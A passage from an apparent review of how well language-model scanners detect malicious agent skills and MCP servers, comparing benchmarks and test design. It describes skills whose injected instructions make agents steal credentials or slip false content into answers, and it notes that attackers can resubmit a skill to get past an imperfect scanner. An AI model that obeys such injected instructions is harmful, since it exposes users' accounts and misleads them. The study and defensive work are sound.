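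The gap between the 4.1% and Anthropic's 94.2% is also a poor measure of progress, because Oliveira and Fiser used older, cheaper models, asked for every possible vulnerability and applied a stricter definition of success.

### Repeated runs on the same code

Unlike a static tool, a model may give different results each time it reads the same files. When Semgrep ran the same prompt on one application three times, it got 3, 6 and 11 findings. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested newer models three times each on real web plugins, and none gave consistent results. Google's Gemini came close, but the others were about as consistent as a coin flip.

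In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), nearly all the variation between repeated scans came from the language model changing its verdict. The researchers scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same settings. Each time, the scanner selected the same 30,594 pieces of code and passed those that remained after filtering to an agent running a small model, gpt-5-mini. On average, three runs together produced 75.8% of the findings from all ten, and five runs produced 85.7%. A typical run reported one of the five vulnerabilities that the researchers tracked, while the ten runs together reported four.

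Auditors can't rely solely on running a model several times and keeping the findings that recur, because recurring findings are not always correct. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a static analyzer made by their employer. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched Snyk Code's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once.

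That suggests stable findings are more likely to be real. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, a flaw that Snyk Code had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. In another, however, all 25 runs wrongly reported a similar flaw in a function that only printed the query and never ran it. Misses could also be stable. In all five of its runs on the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting missed every flaw that Snyk Code had reported involving access to files outside the intended folder.

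Running a model again can therefore find flaws that it missed by chance, but it is unlikely to find those that it consistently misses. Attackers can also exploit chance misses. If an auditor catches a particular malicious skill 80% of the time, and each scan is independent, an attacker who submits the skill five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. A registry could prevent this by keeping a record of what it has rejected, though the attacker could then make small changes between attempts.

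### What a clean report is worth

*SoK* (2026), a review that includes a decade of public vulnerability records, finds that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Researchers also reported several times as many severe bugs that earlier reviewers of widely used code had missed for a decade or longer. Language models are very likely part of the reason.

The number of flaws an auditor finds doesn't show how many it misses. An auditor that finds 100 flaws has a recall of 91% if the code contains 110 and 10% if it contains 1,000. High precision doesn't show that an auditor misses few flaws either, because precision is measured only on the flaws it reports.

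Someone deciding whether to install a component needs to know how often components with clean reports are bad. In the invented registry from the first section, 50 of 1,000 skills were bad and the auditor flagged 10% of the harmless ones. If the auditor had 78% recall, like the best model in Yang and colleagues' test, about 1.3% of the skills it passed would be bad. With 32.5% recall, like the worst model, about 3.8% would be bad, not much better than the 5% risk of picking a bad skill at random. Real registries may be quite different, but the value of a clean report would still depend on recall.

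curl has had several clean or nearly clean reports that did not hold up. In May 2026, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the project. As Stenberg recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Weeks later, they had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. The June release fixed 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, including one that dated from 2001.

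The same thing happened in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort, who writes for the company that sells a competing AI scanner, says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the scanner found six more vulnerabilities within days. Later events support the broader point that vulnerabilities remained. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the 14 October release would fix 22, one serious enough for the project to bring the release forward. Some of these may come from code added since August, because curl changes every day.

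Yang and colleagues' test measures false clean reports in a more controlled way, because all 265 changes contained a flaw. GPT-5.6 sol reported nothing on 41 of them, and on 72 when it ran inside Codex Security. GLM 5.3 reported nothing on only one. However, an agent that reports something on almost every change will rarely give a false clean report, because it rarely gives a clean report at all. To learn how far to trust an auditor's clean reports, its developers would need to test it on both harmless components and components with flaws that someone else had planted or found.

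## Language models as auditors of skills and tool servers

Language models can try to judge whether a step suits a skill's purpose, which fixed rules can't do. Researchers have tested the models on thousands of malicious and harmless skills, but on far fewer MCP servers.

### How a model reads a skill

*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gives a model the whole skill, including its instructions, metadata, scripts and settings, without running any of it. The model compares these parts with the skill's stated purpose and reports anything that could lead an agent to exceed that purpose, the skill's declared capabilities or what the user authorised. Each finding has a category, a severity, an explanation and a quotation from the skill. The scanner discards any finding whose quotation isn't in the skill's files.

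For example, a skill may be described as a PDF-to-text converter, but one of its scripts also reads the user's cloud password. The model should quote the line that reads the password and explain that the conversion doesn't need it. Checking the quotation confirms that the line exists, but not that the explanation is right. The line would be legitimate if, for instance, a reference file showed that the skill saves its results to the user's own cloud storage.

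When models cite code as evidence, they mostly quote it accurately. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 2,792 passages that a model had cited while labelling where data enters and leaves the tools on MCP servers. About 94% matched the code exactly or differed only in formatting. The researchers also read 38 of the passages that didn't match, and found that 35 were still based on real code and three pointed to an unrelated part of the program.

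A model needs to see the whole skill because the evidence may be spread across several files. *MalSkills* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill whose instructions, settings file and script each look ordinary but together show that the skill steals cloud credentials. The MalSkills scanner uses fixed rules, with some help from a model, to list sensitive operations such as reading a file or contacting a server. It then traces how data moves between those operations, and a model judges whether the result looks malicious.

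Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, removing parts of it in turn. The full version caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. Without the model's final judgement, it caught 82 and wrongly flagged 49. Without the fixed rules that list operations, it raised no false alarms but caught only 27. This scanner therefore relied mostly on the rules to find malicious skills and on the model to distinguish them from harmless ones. The result may not hold for subtler attacks, because every malicious skill in the test came from an incident that had already been reported.

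### Twelve scanner configurations compared

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a sandbox. Another 703 came from a public registry, and the scanners rank very differently on those alone.

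| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
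| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

The three scanners with the highest recall all use a general-purpose language model. LLM Guard instead combines fixed checks with small classifiers, according to Mecca and colleagues. They describe Snyk's scanner as partly model-based, but Guo and colleagues classify it as rule-based. Skill Security Scan did worse than random guessing, flagging harmless skills more than twice as often as malicious ones.

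Adding a model to Cisco's rules caught 2,254 more malicious skills and produced 1,081 more false positives, about one for every two extra detections. Adding one to Sentry's rules caught 2,750 more and produced 389 more false positives, about one for every seven. Cisco's scanner used GPT-5.4-mini and Sentry's used Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results don't show that Sentry's scanner is better designed. AI-Infra-Guard also used GPT-5.4-mini, and all three scanners might do better with larger models.

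Guo and colleagues attribute the false positives to the same ability that raises recall. A model can infer that a request to install a helper program is the first step of an attack, but many legitimate skills also install programs, run commands or request access tokens. The model has to judge whether the advertised task justifies the request, and it often gets this wrong.

Some of the false positives may be skills with real security flaws but no malicious intent. Guo and colleagues treated the 4,000 skills as benign because they were among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed its screening. When Mecca and colleagues ran their scanner on 130 skills that another benchmark had classed as normal, it flagged 45, and human reviewers confirmed most of the findings as real weaknesses, though none looked malicious. VirusTotal's count of four false positives probably makes it look more accurate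 than it is, because ClawHub had used VirusTotal in its own screening and had blocked skills that it rated malicious.

In the hypothetical registry where 5% of skills are bad, about 0.1% of the skills that Sentry's full scanner passed would be bad, compared with 4.0% of those that VirusTotal passed. But a flag from Sentry would be much less likely to be correct. If 0.3% of skills were malicious, the share that ClawScan labelled malicious in May, about one in 80 of Sentry's flags would be correct, compared with about two in five of VirusTotal's.

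That estimate may be too pessimistic for Sentry, because popular skills tend to do more, which gives a scanner more to flag. Wang and colleagues also used popular skills as their harmless examples, and MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of them. When they ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries and directories, it flagged only 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. How many malicious skills it missed is unknown. The other 220 flags amount to a false positive rate of about 0.15%. Precision still fell from 95% to 65%, and it varied widely by source. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flags on ClawHub but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory.

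### Attacks that contain no malicious code

Guo and colleagues report recall separately for attacks in code, for attacks carried only by instructions, and for attacks that need both.

| Scanner | Code | Code and instructions | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |

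AI-Infra-Guard missed fewer than 1% of the attacks in code but a quarter of those that used only instructions. Both AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-assisted scanner did worst on instructions that make an agent slip biased or false content into its answers, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them, respectively. Such instructions are hard to judge because legitimate skills also include instructions on what role an agent should play and how it should write its answers.

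Sentry, the strongest scanner in the study by Guo and colleagues, lost only about two percentage points of recall on instruction-based attacks, and its recall stayed above 91% for every type of harmful behaviour. These figures contradict the paper's summary, which says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks. Recall fell sharply for the other scanners, but Sentry's result shows that a large drop isn't unavoidable when using a model.

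The reference labels for these attacks are also weaker. Guo and colleagues could confirm most attacks in code from recorded activity, such as a connection to a particular server. Attacks in instructions often leave no such trace, so GPT-5.4-mini usually judged whether the agent in the sandbox had obeyed a harmful instruction or had noticed and refused it. Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard used the same model in the comparison. If it overlooks some kinds of manipulation both as a judge and as a scanner, those attacks never entered the benchmark, and the two scanners' true recall is lower than the table suggests. Two reviewers agreed with the labels on all 300 generated skills they checked, but all 300 had already passed the automatic test.

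Tools built to check only a skill's scripts or only its instructions did poorly. GuardDog, which caught 89.9% of malicious npm packages, caught only 15.4% of the malicious skills. Detectors built to recognise prompt injection in chat messages flagged too many skills instead. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill, malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues had given these detectors the instructions and scripts as one long text, very different from the short messages they usually examine.

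### Changing the auditing model

Mecca and colleagues compared models by keeping their scanner's prompts and procedure fixed and changing only the model. They used 165 skills from an independent benchmark, each with one planted injection. A model got credit for a skill only if it identified the planted text.

| Model | Planted injections found | Other findings | Failed scans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
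| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 58 | 0 | $15.42 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.4% | 28 | 0 | $10.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | 188 | 0 | $32.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 129 | 2 | $16.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.3% | 106 | 0 | $2.50 |
| Gemma 31B | 92.7% | 62 | 0 | $0.37 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 86.1% | 214 | 0 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.6% | 61 | 26 | $1.83 |

The top three models are too close to rank, since the numbers of injections they caught differ by only one. The weaker open models missed more, and GPT-oss 120B also reported 214 other problems, most of which manual review found to be unsupported or invented. Price is not much of an obstacle to using a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 cost about nine cents per skill, so auditing ClawHub's 68,096 July listings would cost roughly $6,400 if their length were similar.

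DeepSeek V4 Flash has the lowest score, mainly because it failed to complete 26 scans, mostly by returning an empty or unusable answer. It found the injection in 138 of the 139 scans it completed. Retrying failed scans might therefore give much better results with this model. A pipeline that treated an empty answer as "no findings" would pass malicious skills the model had never assessed.

Claude Fable 5, the strongest model that Mecca and colleagues selected, has no score because its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity stopped every run. Looking for an attack in a skill apparently resembled work that the model is meant to refuse. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a usable auditor, and a registry would need to test for refusals whenever it changed models or a provider updated its safeguards. Mecca and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 5, which ran the audit and performed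 as well as Sonnet 5 at about two and a half times the cost.

Every skill in this test contained an injection, so the scores don't measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues' test of MalSkills with five models measured both kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, at 95%, but flagged 24% of the harmless skills. DeepSeek V3.2 flagged only 5% of the harmless skills but caught 71% of the malicious ones. GPT-5.3-Codex had 92% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on both measures, with 70% recall and a 14% false positive rate. GPT-5.3-Codex was the scanner's default model, so the scanner's prompts may suit it best. A registry that changed only the scanner's model could get very different error rates.

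### Why packaged scanners scored lower

Most users run a packaged scanner, whose vendor has already chosen the prompts and rules. Mecca and colleagues tested three of these, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, alongside their own scanner. They tested them on the same 165 skills and another 180 that they had generated.

| Scanner, running Claude Sonnet 5 | Found in the 165 independent skills | Found in the 180 generated skills |
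|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% |
| SkillSpector | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 79% | 93.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 47–86% | 54–94% |

The ranges for AI-Infra-Guard are wide because its reports were often too general to show whether it had found the planted text. All four scanners would score above 95% on both sets if any flag on the skill counted as a success, the rule Guo and colleagues used.

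A stronger model therefore probably explains much of the gap between these results and those in MalSkillBench, where Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-5.4-mini and had lower recall. The attacks also differed, so comparing the two tests can't isolate the model's effect. But when Mecca and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the packaged scanners' detection rates for the generated injections fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the rate for the team's own scanner fell to 91.7%.

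The scanners' instructions to the model also matter. Mecca and colleagues attribute their result to asking the model to reason about the skill's whole workflow, whereas the packaged scanners work from lists of specific threats. Cisco's scanner produced 673 findings on the 165 skills, compared with 199 from SkillSecurer. Many of Cisco's findings concerned general matters such as a vague description or a missing list of permitted tools. A list of threats can still work well, since SkillSpector used one and found almost every injection. However, it often reported the same passage under several headings, and users would have had to read 799 findings.

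The comparison favours SkillSecurer in some ways. Mecca and colleagues designed SkillSecurer, and they built the 180 generated skills from ones in which it had found no problems. They also scored the packaged scanners differently, using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each finding matched the planted text. A manual check agreed with that model in 52 of 64 cases. The independent set is better evidence, and SkillSecurer found only two more injections than SkillSpector in that set.

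### The effect of the question

The wording of the question can change the result even when the model and files are the same. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied tools whose descriptions don't match what their code does. For example, a tool described only as providing weather forecasts might also send the user's searches to an analytics service. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about each of 400 real tools in two opposite ways, then combined the answers.

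| Question | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent with the code? | 47.2% | 95.9% |
| Is the description inconsistent with the code? | 100% | 78.8% |
| Both, with a further query when the answers differ | 97.5% | 96.0% |

The two questions are logically equivalent, but the model tended to accept whichever answer each one suggested. It missed more than half of the mismatches when asked about consistency. When asked about inconsistency, it found them all but also flagged about a quarter of the accurate descriptions. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so the extra query was often needed.

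The question's wording mattered less on artificial examples. The first question had a recall of 91.8% on mismatches the researchers had created deliberately, so a test using only those would have made it look effective.

The combined method's 97.5% recall also overstates its recall on the whole collection. Shi and colleagues tested 200 tools the method had flagged and 200 it had passed, and found five mismatches among those it had passed. But the method passed 15,123 of the 17,030 tools with descriptions. If 2.5% of those were also mismatches, it missed about 380, and its recall was about 83%. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

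Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, likewise found that the same model did better when they gave it a more precise question than existing scanners use.

### Thin evidence on MCP servers

There is little evidence on how accurately scanners audit MCP servers. Few studies measure both misses and false alarms, and those that do cover far fewer components than MalSkillBench. In one of the clearer comparisons, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested three scanners, all using GPT-5.4, on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws.

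| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 92.3% | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 26.9% | 24.6% |

Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable servers only slightly more often than harmless ones, so its flags were almost no help in identifying these flaws. In this setup, the scanner's model read the tools' descriptions and other metadata, but the flaws were in the code, so a better model would probably not have helped much. The scanner mostly flagged tools that sounded powerful. MCPSafetyScanner probed the running servers without using their code as a guide and flagged harmless servers more often than vulnerable ones.

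VIPER-MCP traces data through a server's code and then tries to trigger each suspected flaw. It detected the vulnerabilities in 120 of 130 servers, a recall of 92.3%. Its recall on flaws in general is probably lower, because 67 of those servers were included for vulnerabilities that it had already discovered. If all ten misses were among the other 63, its recall on those was 84%. The misses were of types that it doesn't yet look for.

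Zha and colleagues compared precision on 100 real servers, counting a report as correct only if an analyst could reproduce the problem in a sandbox. Their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, uses a model to connect each tool with the code behind it and identify possible flaws, then filters them with fixed checks.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
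| The same main model without SCAN-MCP | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Some of the unconfirmed reports may be correct, because analysts couldn't test problems that needed a login or an outside service they didn't have. Cisco's scanner ran in a different mode here, checking whether each tool's code matched its description, so its two reports don't show how well it finds other flaws.

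SCAN-MCP's recall for flaws within single tools was at most about 70%, based on results from Zha and colleagues, who did not measure overall recall. SCAN-MCP found 105 confirmed flaws of this kind. The same main model working alone found 58, only 14 of which were among the 105, so there were at least 149 to find. The small overlap also shows how much the surrounding software affects which flaws a model finds in the same servers.

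SCAN-MCP's filters raised its precision but also discarded real flaws. Without them, it produced 519 reports, of which analysts confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports and 44 confirmed ones. That could suit a registry with few reviewers, but a company deciding whether to trust one important server might prefer the unfiltered list.

Other studies leave recall even less certain. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person manually checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and judged that two contained a real problem. The researchers say they can't calculate recall across all servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) ran security tests on 414 internet-facing servers but leaves measuring the tests' precision and recall on labelled examples to later work.

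Auditing each tool separately can also miss flaws that arise only when an agent uses several in sequence. One tool might save a file that a second tool later uses without checking, even though each looks acceptable alone. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such combinations, and analysts confirmed 19 of them, across nine of the 100 servers. When the analysts ran only the last tool in each confirmed sequence, the harmful effect never appeared.

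## How the choice of test set changes the measured result

A scanner's recall depends on the bad components in the test set, and its false positive rate depends on the harmless ones. The tests of skill scanners described so far differ in where the attacks came from, which skills counted as harmless and what counted as a detection. Any of these choices can change a scanner's score by tens of percentage points.

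### Real attacks and generated ones

VirusTotal's recall on the full MalSkillBench was 21.6%. Guo and colleagues also measured recall on just the 703 malicious skills that attackers had published for people to install. Most of the benchmark's other malicious skills were generated for it.

| Scanner | Recall on all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall on the 703 wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
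| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

The wild skills are very similar. Two accounts published 569 of them (81%), and 607 contain instructions for the user or agent to install a fake helper program first. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the 609 wild skills that deliver malware, but only about 14% of the other 94.

Guo and colleagues conclude that VirusTotal did well because most wild skills carry out the one kind of attack it is good at detecting, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their figures imply that VirusTotal caught about 605 of the 609 wild skills that deliver malware, but only about three of the 220 generated skills that do the same. Antivirus engines mostly detect malware their makers already know about, and the researchers had found the wild skills by starting from public reports of attacks. VirusTotal's 87.9%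 therefore probably reflects how well it detects a few known campaigns. On a third test set, in *AgentTrap* (2026), it flagged none of 91 malicious skills, while a language model that read the same skills flagged 80 of them and 2 of 50 harmless ones.

The full benchmark doesn't measure VirusTotal's recall on a live registry either, because Guo and colleagues spread their generated attacks roughly evenly over 108 combinations of method, behaviour and hiding place, including some that attackers rarely use. Only 12 of the 703 wild skills tried to change the agent's goals, identity or instructions. Recall might be close to the wild figure on a registry facing another wave of known malware, and well below 21.6% on one facing new attacks. Separate recall figures for known and new attacks of each type would let a registry estimate its own risk.

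### Skills from unfamiliar sources

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Nearly half of the malicious skills came from MalSkillBench. The original 8,414 malicious records included 875 duplicates, and many of the remaining skills shared a template. They also removed 34 skills with contradictory labels. One was a spreadsheet skill whose file was identical in four AgentTrap test cases, two labelled harmless and two malicious.

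The researchers then trained three simple text classifiers to learn which words or character sequences are typical of malicious skills. The most accurate one learned from words. The researchers tested it in several ways, each time on skills that were not in its training data.

| How the researchers chose the test skills | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| At random, but with no malicious template shared between training and test | 94.6% | 8.7% |
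| Three whole sources held out | 95.6% | 62.4% |

In the random test, the classifier had trained on other skills from the same sources, so it could learn how harmless skills in each source were usually written. When the skills came from unfamiliar sources, it flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. A harmless skill for the website builder Wix appeared in the first and third tests. The classifier passed it after training on other skills from the same source and flagged it after training without them. Recall barely changed, so a study that reported only recall would have missed these false positives.

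The 62.4% false positive rate is a poor guide to the rate on any other source. One source supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, and the training data contained about four malicious skills for every harmless one, which may have made the classifier flag too many skills. With equal numbers of each, the false positive rate fell to 43.3%. Holding out four sources one at a time gave rates from 50% to 93%.

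The same held-out sources also provided a test of three existing scanners, all running without a language model.

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

SkillFortify's result makes it look more reliable than it is, because one of the three sources of test skills was a benchmark from its own developer. The published figures imply that SkillFortify caught 87 of the 90 malicious skills from that benchmark and flagged none of the 90 harmless ones. On the other two sources, it caught 17% of the malicious skills and flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Its rules may suit the attacks that its developer had in mind, which could explain the gap even if they were not written to match specific skills in the benchmark.

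These results are weak evidence of how the scanners perform in normal use. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's SKILL.md, without its scripts, and set a threshold for what counted as a flag, which for SkillSpector was a recommendation to block the skill. SkillSpector found 98.8% of the planted attacks in Mecca and colleagues' test, which supplied whole skills and used Claude Sonnet 5.

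The setup can matter even when the skills are nearly the same. When Guo and colleagues ran Cisco's rules on MalSkillBench, the rules caught 35.6% of the malicious skills. In the combined collection, the rules caught about 480 malicious skills. Even if all 480 came from MalSkillBench, that would be 14% of the skills it supplied. The missing scripts and the severity threshold probably each explain part of the difference. Cisco's recall on the whole collection was 6.4% when only high and critical findings counted, and 12.7% when medium ones did too.

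### Flagging a skill without finding the attack

Most benchmarks count a detection whenever a scanner flags a malicious skill, whatever the reason. Mecca and colleagues report both this looser score and their stricter one for the 165 independently built skills in their study.

| Scanner and model | Flagged the skill | Identified the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer, Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
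| Cisco, Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | about 79% |
| SkillSecurer, GPT-oss 120B | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| SkillSpector, no model | 80.0% | 30–32% |

GPT-oss 120B flagged 163 skills but identified the attack in 142 of them, so it flagged the other 21 for some other reason. A registry that automatically blocks every flagged skill would still stop those 21. But a person reviewing the flags may look at the passage the scanner quoted, decide it is harmless, and approve the skill with the attack still in it.

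If a test counts a flag raised for an unrelated reason as a detection, it gives high scores to scanners that flag almost everything. Checking whether the scanner flagged the planted passage prevents that, but it is harder to score because a scanner might quote a neighbouring line and still explain the attack correctly. This check also requires a known planted passage, which a skill written from scratch to steal passwords may not have.

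### What counts as harmless

In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) ran seven scanners on 17 unmodified skills from Anthropic's official collection. The four scanners that use language models reported risks in every skill, averaging between 6.4 and 9.6 findings per skill. The other three reported risks in nine, five and four skills. If the skills are assumed to be harmless and any finding counts as a flag, the four model-based scanners each have a false positive rate of 100%.

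Kim and colleagues inspected the findings and judged them to be real weaknesses. For example, a skill for Word documents could let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. They also argue that the risks lie in the skills and not in the scanners' biases, because the four scanners reported similar numbers of findings. This is weaker evidence than the inspection, because three of the four scanners run on OpenAI models and all four may tend to list remote possibilities.

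These skills are still reasonable controls in a test for malice, since nobody suspects Anthropic of planting attacks in them, but they are poor controls in a test for vulnerabilities.

The same difficulty affects Mecca and colleagues' test on 130 probably harmless skills. Their scanner flagged 45 of them, a false positive rate of 35% if it is judged on detecting malice. But at least two of three reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 separate findings as real weaknesses, so only 15% of the findings were wrong.

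Mecca and colleagues compare their 15% with false positive rates of 42.4% to 84.0%, which they attribute to the report on SkillTrustBench, the benchmark from which they took the 130 skills. The comparison is misleading because the 15% is a share of findings, while a false positive rate is a share of harmless skills. The comparable figure for their scanner is 35%.

SkillTrustBench comes from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Its 5,520 cases are labelled malicious (2,863), suspicious (1,014) or normal (1,643). The suspicious label separates careless or risky skills from those built to do harm. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) reports much lower false positive rates than Mecca and colleagues quote. Cisco's scanner flagged 24% of the normal skills when running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Tencent's own scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, flagged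 18.67% when running on GPT-5.5.

According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the public scores come from a sample of 556 cases, only 166 of them normal. A false positive rate of 24% means about 40 normal skills were flagged, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 31%. The leaderboard also groups suspicious skills with malicious ones, so a scanner gets credit for flagging either. Under this scoring, AI-Infra-Guard running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had 99.7% recall and a 6.6% false positive rate. Tencent makes both the scanner and the benchmark, and their risk categories match, so other scanners may be at a disadvantage.

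Other tests on SkillTrustBench produced far more false alarms. *SkillSentry* (2026), which proposes a rival scanner, reports false positive rates of 43% to 54% for existing scanners based on models or agents. The 84.0% that Mecca and colleagues quote is for Cisco's scanner, so published figures for that scanner on this benchmark range from 24% to 84%. The studies may have used different models, samples or thresholds. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) tested AI-Infra-Guard on SkillTrustBench with a series of models, whose scores differed most in false positives. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the study also states the model, the threshold and how it treated suspicious skills.

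### A sound test

In a better test, researchers would collect harmless skills from several sources, copy each one and plant one known attack or flaw in the copy. The auditor would examine both versions, including their scripts, without knowing which was which. Any weakness in the original is also in the copy, so the original is a closely matched control. The researchers would decide in advance how severe a finding must be to count as a flag.

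Suppose an auditor flags 190 of 200 altered skills and 150 of the 200 originals. Its recall is 95% if any flag counts, but its false positive rate is 75%, so most of those detections may have nothing to do with the planted attacks. A detection should count only if the auditor identifies the planted change. People should also read the originals before the test, so that a real attack hidden in one of them doesn't count as a false alarm.

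Pairs can't represent every attack, because some malicious skills have no harmless original. The test should therefore also include real malicious skills, with their results reported separately. No single campaign should dominate this added set.

Developers should keep some sources out of the auditor's development, including any tuning of its rules and prompts. Each of these held-out sources should supply both malicious and harmless skills. In Malicious SkillBench, one held-out source contained only malicious skills and another was 96% harmless, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an unfamiliar source from the effect of a different mix of malicious and harmless skills. A language model may have seen public benchmarks during training, so its test set should also include skills written after its training data was collected.

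Test results should include failed scans. Wang, Liu and colleagues left them out, which made no practical difference because only three of 29,220 scans failed. But in Mecca and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Flash's recall was 99% on the skills it finished scanning and only 84% when failed scans were included. A pipeline that holds back skills whose scans failed would catch more attacks but also delay some harmless skills, and the test should count those delays too.

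Every rate should come with a confidence interval. Claude Sonnet 5 found all 165 planted attacks, but a model that misses 1.8% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation implies, because the 165 cases came from 68 attack recipes applied to 33 skills and so were not independent.

The usual methods for calculating intervals can also fail when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing new samples from their results. SkillSpector caught none of the 839 held-out malicious skills, so every new sample also gave a recall of zero, and the interval ran from 0% to 0%. But a scanner that catches 0.3% of such skills would have about an 8% chance of missing all 839.

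Confirming a low false positive rate takes an especially large test set. Even if an auditor raises no false alarms on 166 harmless skills, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.8%. At that rate, an auditor with perfect recall would raise about six false alarms for every malicious skill on a registry where 0.3% of skills are malicious. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless skills with no false alarms. Attackers who adapt their components to a scanner lower its recall, so the recall measured on a fixed test set is an upper limit on its recall against them.

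## Running a component in a sandbox, and changes after approval

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an auditor can run a suspicious component without risking real files or accounts. The run records what the component did on that occasion, which an auditor that only reads the component has to infer.

### What a run records

The container tests with fake credentials mentioned in the first section come from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers logged network traffic, file access and system calls (programs' requests to the operating system). In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) also logged the agent's actions as it used the skill, including commands it refused to run.

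For the PDF converter described earlier, such a log might show a script reading a fake cloud password and sending it to an unfamiliar address. The skill's author can put a plausible explanation in the instructions, but that doesn't change the log.

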